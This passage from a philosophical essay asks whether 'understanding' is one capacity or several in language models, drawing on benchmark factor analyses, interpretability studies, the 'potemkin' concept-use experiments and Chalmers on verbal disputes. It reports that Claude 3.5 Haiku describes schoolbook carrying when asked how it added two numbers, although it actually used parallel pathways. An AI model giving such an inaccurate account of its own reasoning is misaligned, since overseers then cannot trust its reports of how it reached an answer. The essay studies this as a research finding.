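| Test | Loading | Loading × factor | Remainder | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
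| Picture puzzles | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

If the remainders are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For mathematics and reading it would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and for mathematics and picture puzzles, 0.45. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores that the general factor accounts for, which is 81% for mathematics and 25% for picture puzzles.

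In people, a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance across a set of tests. Researchers have found something similar in language models, although their results depend on which models and tests they include. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes two early studies. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models in 2023 and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac later found one general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and also found one factor. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

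Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a single index of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. Such an index assumes a single dimension, but the scores fit it well. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component accounts for about half the variance in the scores, and a second is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second component tend to be good at using computers and other tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude.

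Epoch AI also compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so a model's rank in one subject is a good guide to its rank in another. People who think a model's abilities are unrelated tricks need to explain why the correlation across categories is so high.

However, things can be correlated without working in the same way. Rich countries tend to have better hospitals, roads and telephone networks than poor ones. A factor analysis of these measures would probably produce a strong general factor of "infrastructure", even though a hospital and a road have no working parts in common. The factor would mostly reflect each country's wealth.

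Spearman's equation can't distinguish these cases. Suppose a model uses entirely separate mechanisms for mathematics and reading, but both improve as its developer spends more on training. We could replace "general factor" with "training budget" in the table and get the same scores and correlations.

Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Kearns similarly argues that the general factor in earlier studies largely reflects model size. He fitted a different statistical model, in which a language model's size affects several capabilities and those capabilities affect its scores. His model explained the scores on a public leaderboard more simply than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. This is a good reason not to infer a common mechanism from the factor, but there could still be one,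 because larger models could do better at everything by having more of a single general ability.

Epoch AI calls the two possibilities "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves this ability improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, and companies work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the component is small, and Epoch AI estimated some missing scores from those of similar models.

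Researchers would learn more from an experiment than from comparing finished models. For example, they could train one model further on geometry alone and see whether it also got better at understanding stories. If it did, they would still need to look inside it to find out whether the same mechanism produced both improvements.

A factor that ranks models well may also be a poor guide to how a model compares with a person. Haznitrama and colleagues used a test in which participants open boxes to find hidden tokens and try not to reopen a box unnecessarily. On the harder picture version, eleven people working from memory averaged 0.878 out of 1. Several models scored close to zero, even though they always had a record of their previous moves. GPT-5's score on one version rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the pictures.

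Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember information while models struggle to use information they already have. The design partly guarantees this contrast, because the models never had to remember anything. GPT-5 might also have misread the pictures. Still, the best models matched or beat people on the text versions, so a model can look better or worse than a person depending on how the test presents the same task.

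A general factor is compatible with splitting understanding into several kinds. People's scores on different mental tests correlate, but people still have several kinds of memory.

### A shared workspace

The remaining argument for unity is that the parts of understanding work together closely enough to count as one thing, as the parts of Scarantino's elephant do. Hybrid theorists make the same argument about prototypes, exemplars and theories. Researchers can test this with experiments inside a single model, but not with correlations across models.

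According to *global workspace theory* in neuroscience, the brain contains many specialised processors that mostly work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something with the same function as this workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

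For each token in the model's vocabulary, they found a direction in its internal activity that makes the token more likely, immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to capture the model's general tendency to produce the token rather than its behavior in one context. They call the combinations of a few such directions the *J-space*, which accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity.

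When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They then tested whether different operations use the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the replacement produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the method fails to find them in it.

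This is better evidence for unity than a correlation between scores, because it shows one representation feeding several operations inside a model. If a model has a single representation of France that it uses for many purposes, it would be misleading to describe its knowledge of France as a heap of separate question-and-answer habits. But the same study also found tasks that do not depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space:

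| Task | Normal response | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The model could still write Spanish and notice a stray French sentence while reporting that the passage was in French. The researchers got similar results with eight passages. When they removed the most active J-space directions, the model remained good at multiple-choice questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. At the strongest setting, its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell almost to zero.

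So the study supports grouping a range of flexible reasoning tasks together and separating them from more automatic ones. This separation looks rather like the one between facts, which H.M. could no longer learn, and skills, which he could. The evidence falls short of a double dissociation, which would also require a change that stopped the model writing Spanish but left it able to name the language. Gurnee and colleagues also admit that they can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

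A shared workspace doesn't make everything that uses it one kind of thing either. A hotel's cooks and accountants may read the same noticeboard, but they do different jobs, and a new cook won't learn much about cooking by studying the accountants. Working out how many legs an animal has and choosing a rhyme both use the J-space, but the mechanisms that read from it could still differ greatly.

The model's workspace is also only partly like the one neuroscientists describe in people. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two developers of global workspace theory, and their colleagues call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They point out that recurrent activity, in which signals loop back and sustain one another, keeps information in the brain's workspace but is largely absent from the model. They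 also expect the brain to have specialised workspace neurons, whereas the J-space shares its units with the rest of the model's processing. They consider the second difference largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously, which is the role argument again.

Such differences do matter for prediction. Gurnee and colleagues note that a model can access its internal representations of anything earlier in the prompt, while human working memory fades within seconds. Findings about how people lose track of a thought may therefore not apply to a model, even if both have a workspace.

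Someone who wants to keep "understanding" as one category could propose that to understand something is to have it available in such a workspace. That would be a much more specific role than "giving mostly correct answers", and researchers could test it with the story about Mary by checking whether a representation of her ignorance is active in a model's J-space when the model predicts what she will do. Finding that representation would not be enough, because "Spanish" was active in the J-space even while the model was continuing the passage, a task that didn't depend on "Spanish" being there. Researchers would also have to replace "unaware" with "aware" and see whether the prediction changed.

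## The argument that AI shares some kinds and lacks others

If researchers found that a language model uses a representation of Mary's ignorance to predict what she will do, they would have found something the model may share with people. It would not follow that the model shares everything people mean by "understanding". Partial sharing is the claim that an AI system has some of the kinds that a human mental category covers and lacks others. The argument for it has four premises:

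1. A human mental category, such as "memory" or "understanding", covers several kinds.
2. Those kinds can occur apart.
3. Some standard of sameness tells us when a brain and a network have the same kind.
4. By that standard, an AI system has some of the kinds and lacks others.

If all four are true, asking whether a model understands is like asking whether someone is vaccinated without saying against what.

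The argument is easiest to make about memory. H.M. could learn skills but could not form lasting memories of events, so a person can have some kinds of memory and lack others. Like him, a language model in ordinary use keeps no lasting memory of a conversation, unless other software saves a record, because its weights don't change while people talk to it. The weights do store facts and whatever lets the model write grammatical French, but whether these are the same kinds of memory that people have depends on the third premise.

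Even the first premise is less secure for understanding, because no proposed division of understanding has as much evidence as the split in memory.

### Capacities that come apart in models

Two capacities might always occur together in people, yet a network that learned them differently might have one without the other. The second premise therefore doesn't depend on finding human patients who have only one.

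Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, using separate pathways for the rough size of the sum and its last digit. But if a user asks how it got 95, it describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding without written steps.

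A child who gave that explanation would probably have used that method. Carrying does give 95, and Haiku might well carry if it wrote the sum out, but its explanation doesn't describe how it got this answer. Queloz and Beckmann say that Haiku lacks *cross-capacity integration* here. In people, the abilities to do a task, explain it, predict the result and spot mistakes tend to go together, and the principles people cite in explaining a task are normally the ones they follow in doing it. One sum doesn't show how often models depart from this pattern, though. People may also give the textbook account of something they did by habit, and the study did not compare Haiku with adults.

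Mancoridis and colleagues measured a similar gap on a larger scale. They used 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also identify examples of the concept, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit something so that it became or stopped being an example. They call a failure on these tasks after a correct definition a *potemkin*, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built.

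The table gives the percentage of wrong answers after a correct definition for four of the seven models, and for all seven together:

| Model | Recognise an example | Produce an example | Edit an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

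Guessing would get half of the recognition questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate for this task to make 100% equivalent to guessing. They therefore report an overall rate of 55% rather than 27.5%.

They also considered whether a definition was too little evidence. Requiring a model to classify several examples correctly as well only modestly improved its chances of getting ten more right.

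In one case, GPT-4o explained correctly that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then ended a third line with "soft" to rhyme with "out". When asked, it said these words don't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models have conflicting ideas of the same concept. They asked each model to produce an example, such as a slant rhyme, and then asked it separately whether the result was one. GPT-4o's answers conflicted 32% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's only 2%, even though R1 failed about half of its editing tasks. R1 may have had consistent but mistaken ideas, or it may have found editing hard. The difference between conflicting and consistently mistaken ideas matters for partial sharing, because a conflict suggests that two abilities have separate sources, whereas a consistent mistake could come from one.

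In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then marked the answers. Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked this wrong. Across nine models, 31% of the marks were mistaken. Mancoridis and colleagues treat each mistaken mark as a failure to understand a concept, but some may have been slips in working out the answer.

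The larger problem is that the study did not give the same tasks to people. The paper says that anyone who understood the concepts would avoid some of the models' errors, and nobody who can explain rhyme is likely to rhyme "soft" with "out". But one of the tasks was to judge whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias, and plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might do badly at that. So the study shows that these models can define concepts they fail to use, but not how much more often this happens in models than in people.

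These percentages are for models from 2025 or earlier, but Wu and colleagues found that models from 2026 show a related gap between knowing a fact and acting on it.

### Choosing a standard of sameness

The third premise is the hardest to defend. If two systems share a mental kind only when the same physical parts produce it, then no language model shares any mental kind with a person, because language models have no neurons. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object that this criterion makes sharing logically impossible, when whether a model has a capacity should be an empirical question.

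If sharing a capacity means using the same steps, regardless of what the system is made of, then Haiku doesn't share the schoolchild's capacity, because it doesn't carry when it adds 36 and 59 without writing out its work. But two adults wouldn't share a capacity either if one carried and the other added 60 to 36 and subtracted 1. That is an odd result if the aim is to find out what AI has in common with people in general.

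At the other extreme, we could require only that a system give the same answers as a person. By that standard, Haiku can add, but so can a printed table of sums, and a model that passes an exam shares whatever human capacity the exam is supposed to test. People could therefore reach the conclusion they already wanted by choosing a standard so strict that AI shares no human capacities, or so loose that it shares them all.

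Millière and Rathkopf recommend comparing algorithms, ignoring the material that runs them, and asking whether a system's method is general and flexible. By this standard, a model that had memorised a huge list of sums would not be competent at addition, but a model with a general method would be, even if no person adds that way. They use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the refusal to count any non-human method as genuine competence.

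This is sensible, but an algorithm can be described in more or less detail and generality comes in degrees, so a sceptic can always demand more generality than current models have, and an enthusiast can settle for less. To avoid begging the question, we could set the standard using people before looking at any AI system. The standard would have to count adults who add by carrying and adults who add by rounding as sharing a capacity, while separating a child who can add from one who has memorised the ten sums in tomorrow's test.

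By that standard, Haiku seems to share the adults' capacity, at least for sums of this size. So does a pocket calculator, but this isn't an objection, because few people think adding requires a mind.

This method excludes the extremes but leaves a range of standards, and the right one depends on what we want to predict. A teacher may want to know which sums a pupil will get wrong. A child who always forgets to carry will say 36 + 59 is 85 but will get 31 + 52 right, because that sum needs no carrying. Haiku has no carrying step to forget, and if its estimate were far enough off, it could presumably get either sum wrong by ten. So the teacher can't use what she knows about children's mistakes to predict Haiku's. A shopkeeper who wants only correct totals can treat Haiku and a competent adult as the same.

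Craver made a similar point about kidneys and dialysis machines. Anyone who claims that AI shares a kind with people therefore has to specify which properties we can expect to carry over. Researchers can choose those properties without begging the question, provided they do so before seeing which choice favours their view.

A standard for understanding is harder to set than one for addition. We can give a child a new sum to find out whether she can add or has only memorised answers. We have no comparable test that separates deep from shallow understanding of a story, so we don't know which people a standard should group together. Until we do, the third premise is plausible for addition and some kinds of memory, but we can mostly only hope that it holds for understanding.

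### When a failure shows that something is missing

Even with an agreed standard, the fourth premise requires showing that a system lacks something, and a failed test may not show that. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experiment in which people outperformed language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with several nested clauses. Only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

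Whether language models can reason by analogy is harder to settle. They did well at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but got worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles also require counting through the new alphabet, which models do badly without tools. People have to count too, but they find it easier. So the answer depends partly on whether we consider counting part of reasoning by analogy.

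Queloz and Beckmann give another reason not to infer too much from failure. They argue that language models are *polyphonic*, meaning that many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others, contribute to a single performance. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's panel stands for a layer of the model, and the notes it leaves stand for the information passed to later layers. Each panel reads the earlier notes and adds its own, until the last panel has to give a verdict. Some jurors are experts, others judge witnesses by their manner, and nobody sees the whole case.

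Sometimes the mechanisms have to combine, as they do in Haiku's addition, but sometimes any one of several is enough. GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using attention heads that copy the right name. If researchers disable one of these heads, later ones compensate. Queloz and Beckmann also cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), in which researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could do a task alone, while discouraging the search from reusing connections. The searches kept finding circuits that overlapped very little.

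A model is polyphonic when it uses many mechanisms for one task. This is different from the first premise, that one word covers many kinds, as "memory" covers several capacities. Many mechanisms can serve a single capacity, as a person's two kidneys do, so understanding could be a single kind even if every model were polyphonic.

A model can also use one mechanism for many tasks. Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 units for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find which month comes eight months after June, it adds 8 to 6, gets 14 and converts that to February. We still distinguish knowing the calendar from knowing how to add.

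### TaxiGPT and two fallacies

Polyphony makes it harder to tell what a model lacks. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network, which Queloz and Beckmann call TaxiGPT, to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan from its starting point, destination and earlier turns. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal. But the predictions sometimes implied impossible streets or jumps over other streets, and the network did much worse when the researchers kept forcing the taxi away from its destination. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned the true street map.

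Queloz and Beckmann describe later, forthcoming work with Freitas that recovered an accurate map of Manhattan from TaxiGPT's internal activity. But on long journeys and detours, the network sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. Its signal for that position was too weak, and noise built up until the network placed the taxi at the wrong junction and chose a turn that was impossible at the right one.

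This is a clearer case of partial possession than any of the potemkins, because the researchers identified both what the network had and what went wrong. Someone who looked only at its impossible streets would have concluded that the network had no map.

Queloz and Beckmann describe several ways a good mechanism can fail to produce a good answer. It may never activate, or it may activate but work from the wrong information, as in TaxiGPT. Other mechanisms may override it, as they seem to in the syllogism circuits, or the model may not have enough computation to use it. In one study of models that failed to balance brackets, researchers strengthened the more reliable mechanisms and raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

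Success can be just as misleading. Researchers trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and it did so reliably, but it relied partly on the actors' names. Replacing a name with one that usually appeared in the opposite sort of review often reversed its answer.

Queloz and Beckmann object to the name "potemkin" because it implies a façade with nothing behind it. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that its own words did not rhyme, so there was something behind the façade. Its bad poem doesn't show whether the mechanism GPT-4o needed was missing, inactive, misapplied or overridden.

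They also name two mistakes that researchers can make when looking inside a model. One is the *localisation fallacy*, in which researchers find a reliable circuit that a model uses for a task in some cases, then conclude that nothing reliable produces its answers in cases where that circuit is inactive. That follows only if the model has no other reliable way to do the task.

The *heuristic exclusion fallacy* is to conclude that a model doesn't understand something because its answer depends partly on a crude rule. If a teacher finds that a pupil adds whenever a question contains the word "more", she has good reason to doubt that he understands the question. But a crude rule can be part of a good method. Haiku estimates that 36 + 59 is about 92, which is wrong, and works out that the answer ends in 5, which is also true of 85 and 105. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model chooses the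 number closest to its estimate *E* that has the right last digit. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so the model gets the true sum *N* whenever

$$|E - N| < 5$$

Here the difference is 3, so the answer is 95. Neither pathway is enough alone, but together they give an exact answer if the estimate is close enough.

Both warnings are fair, but they show only that we haven't ruled out a good method. If someone explained every failure by a reliable mechanism dormant in the network, no failure could count against their theory. Researchers found the map in TaxiGPT's case, but nobody has yet found a comparable mechanism for GPT-4o's rhymes, so we should count its ability to apply the rhyme scheme as unknown.

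### Aren't brains like this too?

Brains also have several ways of doing the same thing, which neuroscientists call *degeneracy*. People's knowledge can be patchy as well. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people who are confident they understand a familiar device often discover, when they have to explain it, that they know only fragments. If human minds are polyphonic too, polyphony can't distinguish AI from us.

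Queloz and Beckmann accept that brains are like this, but answer that people's abilities still go together reliably enough for us to infer one from another, and that keeping them together takes effort and outside help. Someone who half remembers Kepler's laws and has to explain them to her children may get out a pen and paper and revise her account until the pieces fit. They say current models don't coordinate their partial abilities as reliably.

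On this account, people and models differ in how well their mechanisms work together rather than in how many they have. Researchers could measure that difference by giving people and models the same sets of tasks, but Mancoridis and colleagues tested only models, so their study doesn't show how large it is. The difference may also be temporary. Venhoff and colleagues showed that some base models can already carry out the steps a reasoning model uses and mainly need help choosing when to use them. A model that writes out and checks its steps may coordinate its abilities much better than Haiku did when it added two numbers without writing out its steps.

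### A list of kinds for AI

AI may need its own mental categories if human ones fit it so poorly. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that research on language models may eventually produce "a novel ontology of cognitive kinds", designed to explain the strengths and weaknesses of machines. They would start by looking for human capacities in models and revise the list as they learned how the models work. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's term *investigative kinds* for human capacities that guide research in this way without being conditions every mind has to meet.

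A new list would also face the problem of splitting. AI researchers already call it "hallucination" when a model makes something up, and Lindsey and colleagues describe what look like two kinds of it in a study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication. When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it says that it doesn't know. Features that lead it to decline are active by default, and recognising a well-known name, such as Michael Jordan, suppresses them. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Features for recognising names were weakly active, and when the researchers inhibited them enough, the model declined to answer.

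The researchers also gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside a conversation format. It continued with "Pickleball", apparently because it was completing the text with a plausible sport. The mistake about Karpathy came from a failed check, but the check seems to have played no part in the pickleball answer. Repairing the check might therefore prevent only the first kind of mistake.

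A separate list for AI would also make comparisons harder. A hospital deciding whether a doctor or a model should read a scan needs some terms that apply to both. Zoologists can call a bat's wing a forelimb when comparing it with a human arm and a wing when studying how bats fly. AI researchers could similarly use two lists for different purposes. But if the two lists had nothing in common, the fourth premise would be false, because AI would share none of our kinds.

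Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, relies less on kinds to describe AI understanding. He says a system understands something about its subject if it has an internal model that tracks real patterns, connects reliably with the subject and supports good predictions. Such understanding comes in degrees, and Freeborn does not claim to have found a natural kind. He thinks artificial neural networks often understand things in this sense, but that their understanding is usually *fractured*.

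Freeborn illustrates this with two systems that learned from Tycho Brahe's records of Mars. The first learned to predict where Mars would appear in the sky on a given date by fitting one curve to its longitude and another to its latitude. It captured real patterns but had no representation of an orbit. The second was built with Kepler's idea that planets follow ellipses around the Sun, and only had to find the details. It estimated the eccentricity of Mars's orbit, a measure of how far it is from a circle, at 0.096, close to the modern figure of 0.093. Freeborn acknowledges that the second system owed much of its success to what he had built into it.

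Most networks are more like the first system. They rely on many local rules, some of which hold only in their training data, and a small change to the input can make them switch rules. Their internal variables often don't match the natural ones for the subject, such as the shape of an orbit, and may mix things that would be more useful apart. Freeborn attributes this to training, which does little to replace a patchwork of rules with something simpler once the patchwork predicts well enough. Nanda and colleagues' network did replace its memorised sums, but only because its training also penalised large weights.

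Fractured understanding differs from having some kinds of understanding and lacking others. In the French exam example, Ben could read French but couldn't hold a conversation. Suppose another student, Chloé, can read and talk about food and travel but not politics. Unlike Ben, she has both skills, but only on some topics. Freeborn's description suggests that models are more like Chloé, while partial sharing would make them more like Ben.

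The potemkins look more like Ben's problem, because in all three subjects models had trouble using concepts they could define. But defining a concept may be easier than using it, since textbooks and dictionaries are full of definitions. Researchers could test the two descriptions by matching the tasks for difficulty and checking whether a model's failures depend on the topic or the type of task.

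Freeborn also thinks that much human understanding is piecemeal, including the understanding people use to catch a ball or play chess. So evidence of fractures would not by itself show that a model understands differently from us.

### Comparing an adult with Claude 3.5 Haiku

A fair comparison has to name a particular model, since one model may have a capacity that another lacks. The table below uses Claude 3.5 Haiku because, although it dates from 2024, researchers have traced an unusual number of its mechanisms. "Shown" means there is good evidence of the capacity in at least some cases. "Not shown" means researchers found something else in the case they examined, or the system as built doesn't do it. The column for a typical adult relies partly on everyday observation.

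| Candidate kind | Typical adult | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Using one idea across different wordings or languages | Shown | Shown: the same features for "small" and "opposite" are active in English, French and Chinese |
| Combining two stored facts | Shown | Shown: replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model changes its answer about Dallas's state capital from Austin to Sacramento |
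| Planning the end of a line before writing it | Shown | Shown: suppressing the planned rhyme "rabbit" produces a new line ending in "habit" |
| Adding two-digit numbers without writing steps | Shown | Shown, if different methods can count as one capacity |
| Reporting how one did the sum | Shown, for deliberate steps | Not shown: it describes carrying but uses parallel pathways |
| Forming lasting memories of new events | Shown | Not shown: its weights don't change during use |
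| Using concepts as well as one defines them | Unknown: Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people | Unknown: they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead |
| Passing a story's content from a language system to a separate system for thinking about minds | Shown, though its role in deep understanding is uncertain | Unknown |
| Classifying things by remembered examples | Shown | Unknown |

The cells can't be added up to show that Haiku has, say, 44% of a human mind, because the rows are capacities of very different sizes, and for most of them we don't know whether they are kinds at all. A stricter standard would also change some of the entries. If addition required carrying digits, the entry for addition would be "not shown" for Haiku, and also for an adult who adds 59 by rounding it up to 60.

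The row about lasting memories is the strongest example of something Haiku lacks, because neuroscientists have independent evidence that this is a distinct kind of memory. But it doesn't separate AI from all people, since H.M. would have had the same entry as Haiku.

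## Whether to keep the word for AI

Researchers can compare Claude 3.5 Haiku with an adult on nine capacities without calling any of them "understanding". AI researchers could therefore stop applying the word to their systems. They could also divide it into narrower terms, redefine it for AI, or keep using it as loosely as everyone else does.

### A program called G0034

The word "understanding" was popular in AI long before language models existed. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand*, Herbert Simon noted in 1977 that it had become increasingly common over the previous five years. He thought AI researchers probably used mental terms more freely than experimental psychologists because behaviourism had left psychologists suspicious of such terms.

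Drew McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made fun of researchers who name parts of their programs after mental abilities. The names make no difference to what a program does. McDermott complained that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" assumes what they ought to show. He said the researcher should call it "G0034" and see whether they can convince anybody that G0034 "implements some part of understanding". He thought that the General Problem Solver, a 1950s puzzle-solving program, would have caused less excitement if it had been called the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

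Melanie Mitchell quotes McDermott's advice in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and extends it to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to measure. When a model beats the human score on a test of "language understanding", newspapers report that it understands language better than people do. Researchers who name features inside models face the same temptation. Lindsey and colleagues could have called one feature "G0034" instead of "preeclampsia". They at least partly justified the name by testing how the model's answer changed when they suppressed the feature.

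McDermott's advice is less drastic than it sounds, because he would restore the word for a program that earned it. His phrase "some part of understanding" also implies that understanding has parts. Some of today's critics go further and describe language models only in mathematical or statistical terms, such as matrix multiplication and pattern-matching. Queloz and Beckmann call these critics "deflationists" and count Noam Chomsky and Emily Bender among them.

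McDermott warned that a name like "UNDERSTAND" can mislead many people, especially the researcher who chose it. Evidence on whether mental words make the public trust AI more is mixed. In 2024 Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, written in either human-like or plain technical terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms, although the type of product made a difference. In 2025 Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked about 400 people which mental states they attributed to a language model, then let them revise their decisions after seeing its advice. People who thought the model was more intelligent took more of its advice, but those who attributed more feelings and experiences to it tended to take less.

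Neither experiment isolates the effect of the word "understand". The first tested many human-like expressions, and the second measured what people already believed. They also provide little evidence about McDermott's main worry, that researchers would mislead themselves. Machery wouldn't accept this uncertainty as a reason to keep the word, because he thinks scientists should drop a term that covers several kinds unless it clearly does more good than harm.

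A purely statistical vocabulary would prevent some bad inferences. People who say that GPT-4o understands rhyme because it can define an ABAB scheme will be surprised when it rhymes "soft" with "out". But the term "pattern-matching" also misleads people, because it leads them to expect a model to fail on anything new. Nanda and colleagues' network correctly added pairs of numbers that were not in its training data.

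### Two doctors and a forbidden word

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called words like "consciousness" and "memory" suitcase words, because people pack many different meanings into them. Anyone who thinks this is true of "understanding" will want to separate its meanings. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) offers a way to start that doesn't require a theory of what those meanings are.

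Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, behind it and on its other side. People who agree on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment can disagree only about what "go round" means.

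We can't always spell out what we mean this neatly, so Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides can still find something to disagree about. The new disagreement must be about more than words and must be part of the original one. A rough test is whether reasonable people who agreed on the new question, either way, would then agree on the old one.

Suppose a hospital is trying out a diagnostic model. Ruth, a doctor there, says the model understands preeclampsia, and her colleague Daniel says it doesn't. Their manager bans "understand" from the discussion, along with "grasp", "comprehend" and other synonyms.

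Ruth and Daniel might disagree about how the model will handle new cases. For example, preeclampsia can begin after childbirth. Daniel might expect the model to miss these cases because he thinks it has learned to look for the disease only in patients whose notes say they are pregnant, while Ruth expects it to catch them. If the results would settle the original question for both doctors, then the hospital can test what they were arguing about.

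Alternatively, they might agree about everything the model can do. Ruth may have meant that it finds the right diagnosis even in unusual patients, and Daniel may have meant that it can't explain how the disease produces each symptom. If each accepts what the other meant, they disagreed only about how to use the word "understanding".

Chalmers has a variant called the subscript gambit for arguments about what something *is*. Let understanding₁ be the ability to diagnose the disease even in unusual patients, and understanding₂ the ability to explain how the disease produces its symptoms. Ruth and Daniel can agree that the model has understanding₁ and lacks understanding₂, but still disagree about whether it needs understanding₂ before it advises patients without a doctor present. They could easily have missed this real disagreement about safety while arguing about the word.

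Chalmers stresses that the same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that debates about AI understanding often stem more from different assumptions about what understanding requires than from disagreement about the evidence. This is probably true of many philosophers, but it wouldn't be true of Ruth and Daniel if they made different predictions about new mothers. Agreement can be verbal too. The researchers who said in the 2022 poll that a text-trained model could understand language may have meant very different things by "understand".

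The method has one exception. If "good" were a language's only moral word, people who gave it up could no longer state their moral disagreements, even if those disagreements were real. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English. But someone who believes that understanding involves a special sort of experience could claim that "understanding" is one of them, because any description of the experience would need a banned word.

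Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. Chalmers adds that words sometimes matter in their own right, for example in laws and contracts. If the hospital's supplier promised software that "understands obstetric emergencies", a court might have to decide what "understands" means.

Marking two meanings of a word with subscripts doesn't show that they refer to two kinds of thing. Understanding₁ and understanding₂ might always depend on the same mechanism, in which case the doctors' two terms would name two signs of one capacity. The method can also miss a difference in kind. Two jade dealers in 1850 could have banned the word "jade" and found nothing to disagree about, even though they were selling two different minerals.

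If experiments found several kinds of understanding, Ruth could report that the model had one kind without leading Daniel to expect the others. But most patients wouldn't learn the new terms, and a phrase like "deep understanding" still contains the old word and may encourage the old inferences.

### Rebuilding the concept under another name

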